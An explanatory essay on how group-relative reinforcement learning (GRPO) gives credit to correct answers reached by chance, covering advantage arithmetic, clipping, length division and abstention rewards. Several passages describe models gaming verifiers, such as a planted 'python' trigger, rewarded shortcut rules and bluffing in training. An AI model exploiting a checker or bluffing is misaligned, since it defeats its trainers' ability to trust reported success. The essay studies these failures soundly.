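# Lucky guesses in group-relative reinforcement learning: how correct answers reached by chance earn credit, and what can be done about it

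## How group-relative training turns right and wrong answers into updates

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, the program compares that answer with a stored reference, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to read or grade the reasoning, but this also means that a correct answer reached by chance earns the same credit as one reached by sound work.

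Most of this training uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt at a question against other attempts at the same question. In the preprint *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison can give lucky answers a large share of the credit and so push models towards guessing. They call the misplaced credit "spurious advantage". Judging their claim requires working through the arithmetic of a single training step.

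### One training step

The step starts from a prompt, which is a training question with its reference answer. The policy, the language model being trained, writes several separate attempts at the question. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, any tool calls and the final answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. The G rollouts for one prompt form a group.

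A verifier then extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the reference. For mathematics, it usually applies hand-written rules for deciding when two expressions are equal. These rules have gaps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of such verifiers, notes that they can reject a correct answer because it includes a unit. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer is judged to match and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

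GRPO converts the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a signed number that says how strongly training should make a rollout more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). For rollout i,

advantage_i = (reward_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Over all eight attempts, these add up to 1.5, and dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.433.

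| | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 right rollouts | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong rollouts | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages sum to zero over the group (2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58, up to rounding). Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', use rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages because the change of scale affects the numerator and denominator equally. The advantages do depend on how many of the eight answers are right. With four right answers instead of two, each right answer would have an advantage of only +1, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when it is rarer in its group.

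GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in a right rollout more probable in its context and each token in a wrong rollout less probable. Clipping limits this change by removing the incentive to shift a token's probability far from its value at the time of sampling, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model. Neither limit depends on whether the reasoning is good. If a rollout contains a false step but ends in a right answer, the tokens in the false step receive the same advantage of +1.73 as the rest.

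A group in which all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, produces no update from the rewards, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such groups occur on both very easy and very hard problems. They give the chance of a mixed group as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of a right answer on one attempt and G is the group size. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty gets a mixed group of eight only about a third of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated from the solve rates of some 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely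 right or entirely wrong.

### Where the method came from

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save memory and computation. The standard algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained a second network of comparable size to predict how well each attempt would do, then compared the result with that prediction. GRPO dropped the second network and used the group's average score instead. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a trained reward model, a network that estimates quality, so the rewards were not yet simple right-or-wrong marks. The paper also described a version that scores each reasoning step separately.

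*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) kept the formula but changed the source of the reward. For the model R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI used rules that checked the final answer and, as a lesser requirement, that the reasoning appeared between set tags. The rules placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 outputs per question. Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and others adopted the method. DeepSeek-AI had considered learned reward models for these tasks, including ones that grade individual steps, but left the reasoning ungraded, partly because of cost and partly because such models had proved open to exploitation in large-scale training.

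### What counts as a lucky guess

One of the test problems that Wang and colleagues print is to find the largest factor of 54,321 that is less than 54,321. The options are (A) 6, (B) 121, (C) 18,107 and (D) 54,320. The number is odd, so 2 is not a factor, but its digits add up to 15, so 3 is. The largest factor below 54,321 is therefore 54,321 divided by 3, which is 18,107, or option C.

Suppose this problem is a training prompt with eight rollouts, two of which end in C. One of the two did the division. The other wrote a few lines about digits that led nowhere and then picked C. The second is a lucky guess, meaning a rollout whose final answer is right although its reasoning does not support that answer. Both rollouts receive +1.73 on every token. Training can also penalize valid reasoning. Wang and colleagues show a small model, trained with GRPO, that worked out 18,107 on this problem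 and then answered B. In the imagined group, that rollout would receive −0.58 on every token, including those in the valid division.

The guess rate, written p_g, is the probability of reaching the right answer without reasoning. For a blind pick among four options it is 1/4, so blind picking yields two right answers out of eight on average. By Xia and colleagues' formula, a policy with no ability on four-option questions, picking uniformly, would still get mixed groups of eight about 90% of the time. On an open question equally far beyond its ability, the same policy would nearly always fail all eight times, and the prompt would produce no update. Multiple choice therefore leads to updates based on chance results in many groups that would otherwise produce none. The formula for one group does not show whether those updates push the policy in any consistent direction.

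The definition has borderline cases. A rollout might rule out 6 because 54,321 is odd, rule out 54,320 because it is one less than 54,321, and then pick at random between the other two options. Such a rollout combines reasoning and guessing. Three other things are distinct from a lucky guess, but the literature does not always distinguish them.

A verifier can mark a wrong answer right. Gupta and Joshi call this a false positive and cite an audit that found a checker accepting answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. If the factor problem were asked as an open question, such a checker would accept 18,108. A lucky guess involves no such error, because C is the correct answer. A more accurate answer checker would therefore reject 18,108 but still reward the lucky C. On mathematics, rule-based checkers already rarely accept a wrong answer (the survey puts their precision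 at 0.99 or higher), and their more common error is rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi add that if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning and not just correct answers, a right answer reached through flawed steps also counts as a false positive. That is a fair point about what the reward is for, but a program that compares only final answers cannot detect flawed steps.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a rollout with the right final answer and at least one logically invalid step. This class is much wider than lucky guesses, because a derivation can be flawed without being a guess. For example, another of Wang and colleagues' models answered the factor problem correctly after falsely stating that the largest factor of a number is its smallest positive factor. It then tested 2, tested 3, divided, and got 18,107. The division produced the answer,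 so it would be odd to call that luck. "Lucky guess" better fits a case from Ding and colleagues' collection, where a model had to find a constant k in a cubic equation. An algebra slip gave it the wrong equation. It tried k = 5, computed 60 where it needed 0, and remarked that this was an error, but still gave 5 as its final answer, which was correct even though the written work contradicted it. Both rollouts are flawed positives, so although Ding and colleagues found flawed positives to be common among correct answers, their counts cannot be read directly as counts of guesses.

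Gaming occurs when training reinforces an output that the verifier rewards whether or not the problem is solved. The model need not intend this, since a rewarded trick becomes more frequent in the same way as a rewarded proof. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors, which a policy cannot learn to cause, from systematic ones tied to some feature of the response. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the word "python" triggered a false positive from a deliberately faulty checker for arithmetic problems. The model trained with that checker solved 0.6% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A lucky guess differs in that the answer is correct and the method works only some of the time. A blind pick among four options fails three times in four, however often the policy repeats it. In the same experiments, a trigger that worked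 only half the time did not come to dominate the model's responses. This suggests that reliability matters a good deal, but a planted trigger differs from a guess, so the result may not fully apply to guessing.

Wang and colleagues identify three settings in which right answers without sound reasoning are common enough to be a concern. The most obvious is a small answer set, as in multiple-choice tests, where a policy can guess at random and be right at a predictable rate. The second is ordinary open mathematics collections, where many answers are small whole numbers, like the 5 in the cubic problem, that a model can reach without solving the problem. The third is the search agent, a model that issues search queries over several turns before it answers. Many routes, including ones with useless or mistaken searches, can lead to the same correct answer and earn the same reward.

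## How much weight the formula gives to a lucky guess

A lucky guess receives the same advantage as any other correct rollout in its group, so its credit depends only on how many rollouts are correct and how many are wrong. Write n+ for the number correct and n− for the number wrong, so that G = n+ + n−. The calculation for two right answers out of eight then generalizes to any mixed group:

1. The mean reward is n+/G.
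2. A correct rollout lies 1 − n+/G = n−/G above the mean, and a wrong one lies n+/G below it.
3. The variance is the average squared distance, [n+(n−/G)² + n−(n+/G)²]/G. Taking out the common factor n+n− leaves n+n−(n− + n+)/G³, which is n+n−/G². The standard deviation is therefore √(n+n−)/G.
4. Dividing the distances by the standard deviation gives √(n−/n+) for each correct rollout and −√(n+/n−) for each wrong one.

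G cancels in the last step, so four right answers out of sixteen earn the same advantages as two out of eight.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived these weights in terms of the policy's success rate p on the prompt: √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues obtain the same result and credit him. When the policy succeeds less than half the time, the formula reinforces each correct answer more strongly than it penalizes each wrong one, and above one half it does the reverse. Mroueh considers this sensible, since a policy that seldom succeeds ought to learn a lot from its successes. Wang and colleagues agree for open questions, where a rare success usually reflects a rare piece of sound reasoning, but they object for questions that a policy can answer correctly without reasoning.

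For a group of sixteen, the size they use in their mathematics experiments, the weights are as follows.

| Correct rollouts in the group | Advantage of each correct rollout | Sum over correct rollouts | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | 6.93 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | 8.00 | −1.00 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that a lone correct rollout gets almost four times the weight of a correct rollout in an evenly split group. But the total weight on the correct rollouts is √(n+n−), where n+ and n− are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts, so it is largest when the group splits evenly. Bay and Yearick prove a matching result for the whole update. Each rollout has a direction in which changing the model's parameters makes that rollout more likely. The update from one prompt is the average direction for the correct rollouts minus the average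 direction for the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier is 0.24 with one correct rollout in sixteen and 0.50 with eight, so a lone correct rollout gets a large share of a fairly small update.

Part of the imbalance comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize this step in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for overweighting very easy and very hard questions. Without the division, a correct rollout would get n−/G, which is 0.94 when it is alone among sixteen and 0.50 in an even split, so subtracting the mean would still give a lone success nearly twice the weight. The division may shift less weight in practice than the formula suggests. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable parameter, with groups of eight. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received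 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it.

Group size also limits how much weight a correct rollout can get. The weight is highest when only one of the G rollouts is correct, and it then equals √(G−1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.94 for groups of 64. If the policy's true success rate is 1%, Mroueh's formula gives a weight of 9.95, but a group of sixteen can give at most 3.87. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that when the success rate is below 1/G, a correct rollout in a group with both correct and incorrect answers always gets less weight than its true success rate implies. They regard this as a defect and propose raising the weight on hard prompts. However, their analysis treats every answer marked correct as a real success, and on a guessable question their correction would also raise the weight of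 lucky guesses.

### How much of the credit belongs to reasoning

To separate the two sources of success, Wang and colleagues write the probability of a correct answer as

p_q = p_r + (1 − p_r) p_g

where p_r is the probability of reaching the answer through reasoning, and p_g is the guess rate, which applies whenever reasoning has not produced the answer. The probability that a given correct rollout came from reasoning is then p_r/p_q.

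On a four-option question, p_g = 1/4. If the policy reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time (p_r = 0.1), then p_q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 and the reasoning share is 0.1/0.325, or about 31%. A group of sixteen would contain 5.2 correct rollouts on average, 3.6 of them guesses. If p_r is 0.5, p_q rises to 0.625 and the reasoning share to 80%, and the group would average ten correct rollouts, two of them guesses. Reasoning and guessing produce equal numbers of correct answers on average when p_r is 0.2.

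The split is a simplification because it assumes that whenever reasoning fails, the policy guesses with a fixed chance of being right. A policy that has ruled out two wrong options has a better than 1/4 chance. A policy that has made a common mistake may do worse, because people who write multiple-choice questions often choose wrong options (distractors) to match common mistakes.

The reasoning share does not depend on n+. If the rollouts for one prompt are independent, the only correct rollout for a prompt is no more likely to be a guess than one of eight correct rollouts. The formula changes the total credit for the prompt with the number of correct rollouts, but the expected fraction that goes to guesses stays the same. The constant weight that Wang and colleagues propose as a remedy would not change that fraction either.

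When prompts differ in difficulty, the rarity of correct answers in a group helps indicate whether they were guesses. Suppose that the policy can only guess on half of a set of four-option prompts, and that p_r is 0.5 on the other half. In groups of sixteen with four correct rollouts, about 99% of those correct rollouts would be guesses, because nearly all such groups come from the prompts that the policy cannot solve. In groups with eight correct, the figure would be about 31%. Wang and colleagues therefore have a reasonable basis for suspecting rare successes, but that basis is the mixture of prompts, not the weighting formula.

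They are less convincing on open questions, where they argue that the guessed part of the credit is at most about p_g. Their inequality gives a looser limit, p_g/p_q, and the difference matters on hard problems. If the guess rate is 1% and the policy also reasons its way to the answer 1% of the time, about half of its correct rollouts are guesses. About three quarters of those guesses would be the only correct rollout in a group of sixteen and so receive the maximum weight. A low guess rate therefore keeps the guessed share of the credit small only if the policy reaches the answer by sound reasoning much more often than by guessing.

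### How often a guess stands alone

Wang and colleagues' main example is a four-option question with one correct rollout out of sixteen. Blind guessing would give four correct on average, so this group did worse than chance, yet its one correct rollout still gets an advantage of 3.87. They do not calculate how often blind guessing would produce such a group, but the binomial formula gives the answer. The remaining figures on blind guessing in this discussion are calculated from that formula, not taken from their preprint.

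A policy that picks uniformly among four options gets exactly one hit in sixteen attempts with probability 16 × (1/4) × (3/4)^15, or about 5.3%. If the policy also has some reasoning ability, with p_r = 0.1, the probability falls to 1.4%. Blind guessing usually produces three, four or five hits (61% of groups), and each hit then gets an advantage between 1.48 and 2.08.

If the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, Wang and colleagues put the guess rate at 1/21, assuming that a guesser picks all 21 integers equally often. The probability that a group of sixteen blind guesses contains exactly one hit is then 16 × (1/21) × (20/21)^15, or about 37%. About 46% of groups contain no hit and produce no update. Among the groups with any hit, about two thirds have exactly one. The table also includes the integers from −100 to 100, and every row assumes blind guessing in groups of sixteen.

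| Possible answers | Groups with exactly one hit | Share of groups with any hit that have exactly one | Average weight on a lucky guess | Average total weight on lucky guesses, per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 1.65 | 6.59 |
| 21 | 36.6% | 67.6% | 3.13 | 2.39 |
| 201 | 7.4% | 96.3% | 3.78 | 0.30 |

In a group of 16 rollouts, a lucky guess gets the maximum weight of 3.87 when it is the only correct answer. This happens most often with 16 possible answers, in 38% of groups. With 201 possible answers, almost every lucky guess gets the maximum, but lucky guesses are rare. Multiple choice gives each lucky guess less weight but produces many more of them, so the total weight on guesses per group is nearly three times that for questions with 21 possible integer answers.

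The claim that guesses do most harm when successes are rare is therefore only partly right. A single correct guess receives the most credit when successes are rare, but the total credit for guesses on a prompt is greatest when correct guesses are common. Wang and colleagues present multiple choice as the clearest case of spurious advantage. The totals support them, but the weight of 3.87 in their illustration is unusual for multiple choice.

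Assuming blind, uniform guessing can make the estimated guess rate too low or too high. A model asked for a small integer probably offers 2 more often than −7, which raises the guess rate on problems whose answer is 2 and lowers it on others. On multiple choice, a tempting distractor can make correct answers much rarer than chance. If only one attempt in sixteen picks the right option, a lone correct rollout appears in 38% of groups, as it does with sixteen equally likely answers. That rollout might have picked the right option by accident, or it might be the one attempt that avoided the mistake behind the distractor.

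### Why clipping leaves the weight in place

A reader might expect clipping, which GRPO inherits from Proximal Policy Optimization, to cap a weight as large as 3.87. It limits a different quantity, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. Mroueh shows that for a correct rollout the clipped objective reduces to

advantage × min(ratio, 1 + ε)

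where ε is a small constant, often 0.2. The advantage stands outside the part that the clip limits. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.50 stops attracting further reinforcement once it reaches 0.60, and this ceiling is the same whether the advantage is 1 or 3.87.

At the first update after sampling, the current policy is still the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio is 1, no token has reached the clipping ceiling, and the full advantage multiplies the gradient. Bay and Yearick leave clipping out of their analysis for this reason. Clipping can matter if the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, because tokens with a large advantage tend to reach the ceiling sooner and then stop contributing to the gradient while the others continue. It may therefore narrow the difference in weight between a lone success and a success in an even split, by an amount that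 depends on the training setup. Wang and colleagues' statement that clipping "hardly removes" the amplification is most likely to hold when training uses each batch once or only a few times.

### Short guesses and the division by length

The standard GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so each token's weight is the rollout's advantage divided by the rollout's length. Suppose a group of sixteen has four correct rollouts, including a guess of 40 tokens and a derivation of 400. Both have an advantage of 1.73, but the weight per token is 1.73/40, or 0.043, for the guess and 0.0043 for the derivation. A guess that skips the working is likely to be short, so dividing by length adds to whatever weight it gets from the mix of correct and incorrect rollouts in the group.

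Liu and colleagues identified this effect as a bias towards brevity in correct answers. Wrong answers are biased towards length, because a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over more tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account. The experimental evidence is mostly about wrong answers, though. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with standard GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under standard GRPO, responses kept growing even after reward began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Because the comparison changed both divisions together, it cannot isolate the effect of dividing by length. It also doesn't show correct answers shrinking into guesses.

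*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO training as "not very significant" because the contributions from correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance within a step. The advantages of correct and wrong rollouts do sum to zero in every group, but this does not even out the credit among the correct rollouts, where the 40-token guess still gets ten times as much per token as the derivation. However, a wrong 40-token guess is also penalized more per token, and blind picking on a four-option question produces, on average, three wrong guesses for every right one.

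### Size and direction

The advantage only partly determines how much a rollout contributes to the update. Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that the contribution is the advantage multiplied by a second factor, which depends on the rollout's tokens and the current policy, so they make no claim about absolute gradient sizes. This second factor can vary a great deal. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient on the chosen token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. That difference is 0.75 for an answer letter the policy picked blindly from four, and 0.03 for a letter that follows from a finished derivation and already has a probability of 97%. If the two rollouts have equal advantages and equal lengths, the gradient is 25 times as large for the guessed letter.

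A large push towards one kind of success need not raise success overall. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an exact example with three outcomes: a 100-step failure with probability 10%, a one-step success with probability 10%, and a 100-step success with probability 80%. With the division by length, the expected update strongly favors the one-step success, which gains probability partly at the expense of the long success, and the probability of failure rises. Schwab analyzes a method that takes one rollout per prompt and compares it with rollouts for other prompts, so the example does not carry over directly to GRPO groups. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a related result, that two rewards with the same expected value at the start of training can lead a model to opposite behavior.

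A policy that guesses produces both lucky and unlucky guesses, often in nearly the same words. Group-relative training reinforces the lucky ones and penalizes the unlucky ones, and √(n−/n+) does not determine which effect is stronger.

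## Whether guessing gains ground on average

Whether training favors guessing depends on the average over lucky and unlucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives such an average for GRPO and proves that, under two assumptions, training favors correct reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. This result is the strongest theoretical reply to Wang and colleagues.

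### The theorem

Wen and colleagues sort the rollouts for one prompt by whether their reasoning is correct, meaning that it sets out the necessary and accurate logic leading to the answer. They use three probabilities:

- p_c is the chance that a rollout's reasoning is correct.
- α is the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning.
- β is the chance of a right answer after incorrect reasoning, which includes guessing.

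The first assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β. They justify it by the knowledge and logic that a model acquires in pretraining. The second is that the group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to lie close to their expected values. The theorem is that correct reasoning then has a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one. The proof has four steps:

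1. The mean reward is μ = p_c α + (1 − p_c) β.
2. Correct reasoning earns α on average, which exceeds the mean by (1 − p_c)(α − β). Incorrect reasoning earns β, which falls short of the mean by p_c(α − β).
3. Dividing both differences by the standard deviation, a positive number, leaves their signs unchanged.
4. The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, so p_c rises.

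The first three steps are algebra, but the fourth requires that training can make correct reasoning more likely without also making similar-looking incorrect reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only the optimization and does not guarantee that the improvement carries over to new questions.

### Reasoning against guessing

A policy cannot simply produce correct reasoning at will. It can attempt a derivation, which may fail, or it can guess. A model with just these two strategies makes the comparison clearer. (The model's worked figures below are illustrations, not results from the papers.) Suppose that a share m of the rollouts for a prompt reasons and succeeds with probability s, while the rest guess and succeed with probability g. The mean reward is ms + (1 − m)g, and subtracting it gives the expected advantages before division by the standard deviation:

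reasoning: (1 − m)(s − g)

guessing: −m(s − g)

On a four-option question, a guess is correct with probability g = 0.25. If half the rollouts reason, and reasoning is correct with probability s = 0.6, the mean reward is 0.425, so reasoning gets +0.175 on average and guessing gets −0.175. If only one rollout in twenty reasons, reasoning gets +0.33 and guessing only −0.02, because nearly all the rollouts are guesses and are mostly compared with one another. If no rollout reasons, guessing gets exactly zero on average, because the unlucky guesses cancel the advantages of the lucky ones, which may still be large.

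The direction of this result is the same for any group size above one. A rollout's advantage depends only on its own mark and the marks of the others in its group. Let a be the average advantage of a right answer and b that of a wrong one. A reasoning rollout then gets sa + (1 − s)b on average, a guessing rollout gets ga + (1 − g)b, and the difference is (s − g)(a − b). Since a is positive and b is negative, the difference has the same sign as s − g. The large weight on rare successes affects a − b, and so how strongly the update favors one kind of rollout on that prompt, but it cannot change which kind is favored. The same holds for any formula that gives right answers positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones, with a total of zero in each group, including the replacement that Wang and colleagues propose.

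In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reached an equivalent result while studying unreliable verifiers. They define J as the rate at which the verifier accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In large groups, the gap between the two expected advantages is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If we substitute reasoning for good solutions and guessing for bad ones, J is s − g. They predict that bad solutions eventually die out when J is positive, and that a smaller positive J only slows this down. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted the rewards by varying amounts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the prediction that the direction of learning depends on the sign of J, although they added the errors artificially and did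 not study guesses.

### When guessing wins

The signs flip when reasoning does worse than chance. Suppose that on a four-option question, one derivation in ten is sound and the other nine make a common mistake that leads to the distractor written to match it. Then s = 0.1 and g = 0.25. If half the rollouts reason and half guess, the mean reward is 0.175, so relative to the mean, reasoning gets −0.075 on average and guessing gets +0.075.

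The theorem's first assumption still holds in this example, because sound derivations always reach the right answer, so α is 1, while β is only about 0.13. Each sound derivation has an advantage of +0.825 before division and each failed one −0.175, but there are nine times as many failures. If training can strengthen the sound derivations separately, p_c rises as the theorem predicts. If it mainly changes how often the policy attempts a derivation, attempts become rarer and p_c falls. On prompts far beyond a model's ability, p_c seems more likely to fall, because the model has few sound derivations to learn from.

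A shortcut can also gain ground when guessing as a whole loses. In the example with s = 0.6 and g = 0.25, suppose that a quarter of the guesses follow a rule that is right 70% of the time, while the others are right 10% of the time. On the factor problem, for instance, "take the largest odd option" happens to give 18,107. Guessing still succeeds 25% of the time overall and still loses on average. But rollouts that use the rule get an average of +0.275 before division, compared with +0.175 for those that reason, so training would keep the rule as it removed the poor guesses.

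The rule would not necessarily overtake reasoning, because it appears in only one rollout in eight and training therefore reinforces it less often. Rad and colleagues find that among equally successful solutions, the one most common at the start takes over. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when a model's biases or false beliefs lead to right answers. They suspect this explains the poor readability and mixed languages of R1-Zero's output, but do not test the idea. Once every answer in a group is right, the group produces no update that could correct the reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' training run, on questions the model had fully learned, an AI judge found that a median of only about 70% of right answers had correct reasoning.

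#### Effects across prompts

The analysis so far treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same model parameters. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how far an update on one prompt can carry over to others, using a task where the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In some problems the conclusion follows, and in others it does not. Before reinforcement learning, an update on a problem of one kind moved the verdict on problems of the other kind about as much as on problems of its own kind.

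Because of this sharing, the weighting formula can affect the direction of training. Suppose a policy has a single tendency to reason, which applies to every prompt and leads it to reason on half its rollouts. Its reasoning succeeds 60% of the time on easy four-option prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones, so easy prompts push it towards reasoning and hard prompts push it towards guessing. Without division by the standard deviation, guessing gains overall once hard prompts exceed 70% of the set. With the division, in large groups, the threshold falls to 64%, because the division gives hard prompts more weight. The formula that Wang and colleagues propose would raise it to 77%. Their concern about the weight on rare successes is therefore justified in this setting, but the shift is moderate and matters only if many prompts already favor guessing.

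A habitual answer can spread in the same way. Suppose C is the right option on 30% of four-option prompts and the policy picks letters uniformly. Averaged over the prompts, the advantage of answering C is 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05 before division by the standard deviation, and the advantage of each other letter is about −0.017. Training then favors C even where nothing in the question points to it, and the success rate of guessing can rise from 25% to 30%. In open-ended math problems, the same could happen with a small whole number that is unusually common among the reference answers.

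#### Small samples

The expected advantages are averages over many groups, but a prompt may appear only a few times in a training run. With s = 0.6, g = 0.25 and half the rollouts reasoning, the average push towards reasoning reaches twice its sampling error after about two groups of sixteen rollouts. With s = 0.3, this takes about 85 groups. Until then, chance can easily favor guessing on that prompt, though the errors partly cancel across prompts that share parameters. Rad and colleagues compare the effect to genetic drift and show that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. If s equals g, only the drift remains, as in experiments with random rewards.

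Chance can affect the outcome of a whole run when two strategies have similar payoffs. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a bluff earned a guaranteed reward, while an honest answer earned a larger one only if a checker accepted its supporting work. At one setting where bluffing initially earned slightly more on average, one of two otherwise identical runs ended mostly honest and the other did not. The two runs had matched in honesty and in the quality of their supporting work through step 30.

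### Correcting the reward for chance

One remedy is to subtract what guessing would earn. Some exams have done this by deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with k options, so that a blind guess earns zero on average. With four options, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point.

Under GRPO this has no effect. In the earlier group with two right answers out of eight, the mean is now (2 × 1 − 6 × 1/3)/8 = 0 and the standard deviation is 0.577, so the advantages are 1/0.577 = +1.73 and −0.333/0.577 = −0.58, exactly as before. As with rewards of +1 and −1, replacing each reward r by cr + d, where c is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean cancels d and dividing by the standard deviation cancels c. Any two reward values, with the higher one for right answers, can be obtained from 1 and 0 in this way, so no choice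 of two values can correct for guessing.

Dropping the division makes the correction counterproductive. The d still cancels, but a gap of k/(k − 1) remains between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The gap is 4/3 for four options and 2 for a true-or-false question, so the correction would give the most weight to the questions that are easiest to guess.

Deducting marks for wrong answers discourages guessing in an examination because a candidate can leave a question blank and score zero. If candidates had to answer every question, the deduction would only rescale the marks. Training also needs a third outcome, besides correct and incorrect, to change the incentive to guess.

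### Guessing against "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, because any chance of being right gives a guess a positive expected score. They propose telling the model in the prompt that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a stated number of points. If the penalty is λ and the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, so answering beats abstaining on average when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

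| Penalty λ for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer | Average reward, blind guess among four | Average reward, guess between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1/3 | above 25% | 0 | +0.33 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The examination deduction of 1/3 now makes a blind guess among four options as good as abstaining, and any larger penalty makes the guess worse. If a policy has ruled out two of the options, abstaining is better only when the penalty is above 1.

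Raising the penalty also discourages imperfect reasoning. A derivation that succeeds 60% of the time earns +0.2 on average with a penalty of 1 and −0.6 with a penalty of 3. Training with a penalty of 3 would therefore favor abstention on a prompt that the policy can usually solve. The penalty does not change whether reasoning or guessing earns more on average, because the difference between their average rewards is (1 + λ)(s − g). Where reasoning does worse than chance, guessing still earns more than reasoning, but abstaining can earn more than either.

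Several groups have built this reward into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses an adjustable penalty, and setting it to zero gives the usual reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varies the reward for abstaining, on a medical multiple-choice set and on mathematics. With four options, a blind guess earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining is better even if it carries a small penalty. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the plain +1, 0, −1 scheme for fixing the threshold for answering at 50% on every question. It instead gives +1 for abstaining when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This widens the difference in reward between answering and abstaining on very hard and very easy questions, but the two still have the same average reward at 50%.

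*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two-valued and three-valued rewards using GRPO on factual questions. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so neither gains an advantage. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0, so training favors it. The table gives the paper's averages over four test sets for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no access to documents. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

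| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with the three-valued reward, but about 60% of the answers the model gave were right, up from 37%. These were open questions with many possible answers, so the experiment is better evidence about unsupported answers in general than about lucky guesses on multiple choice.

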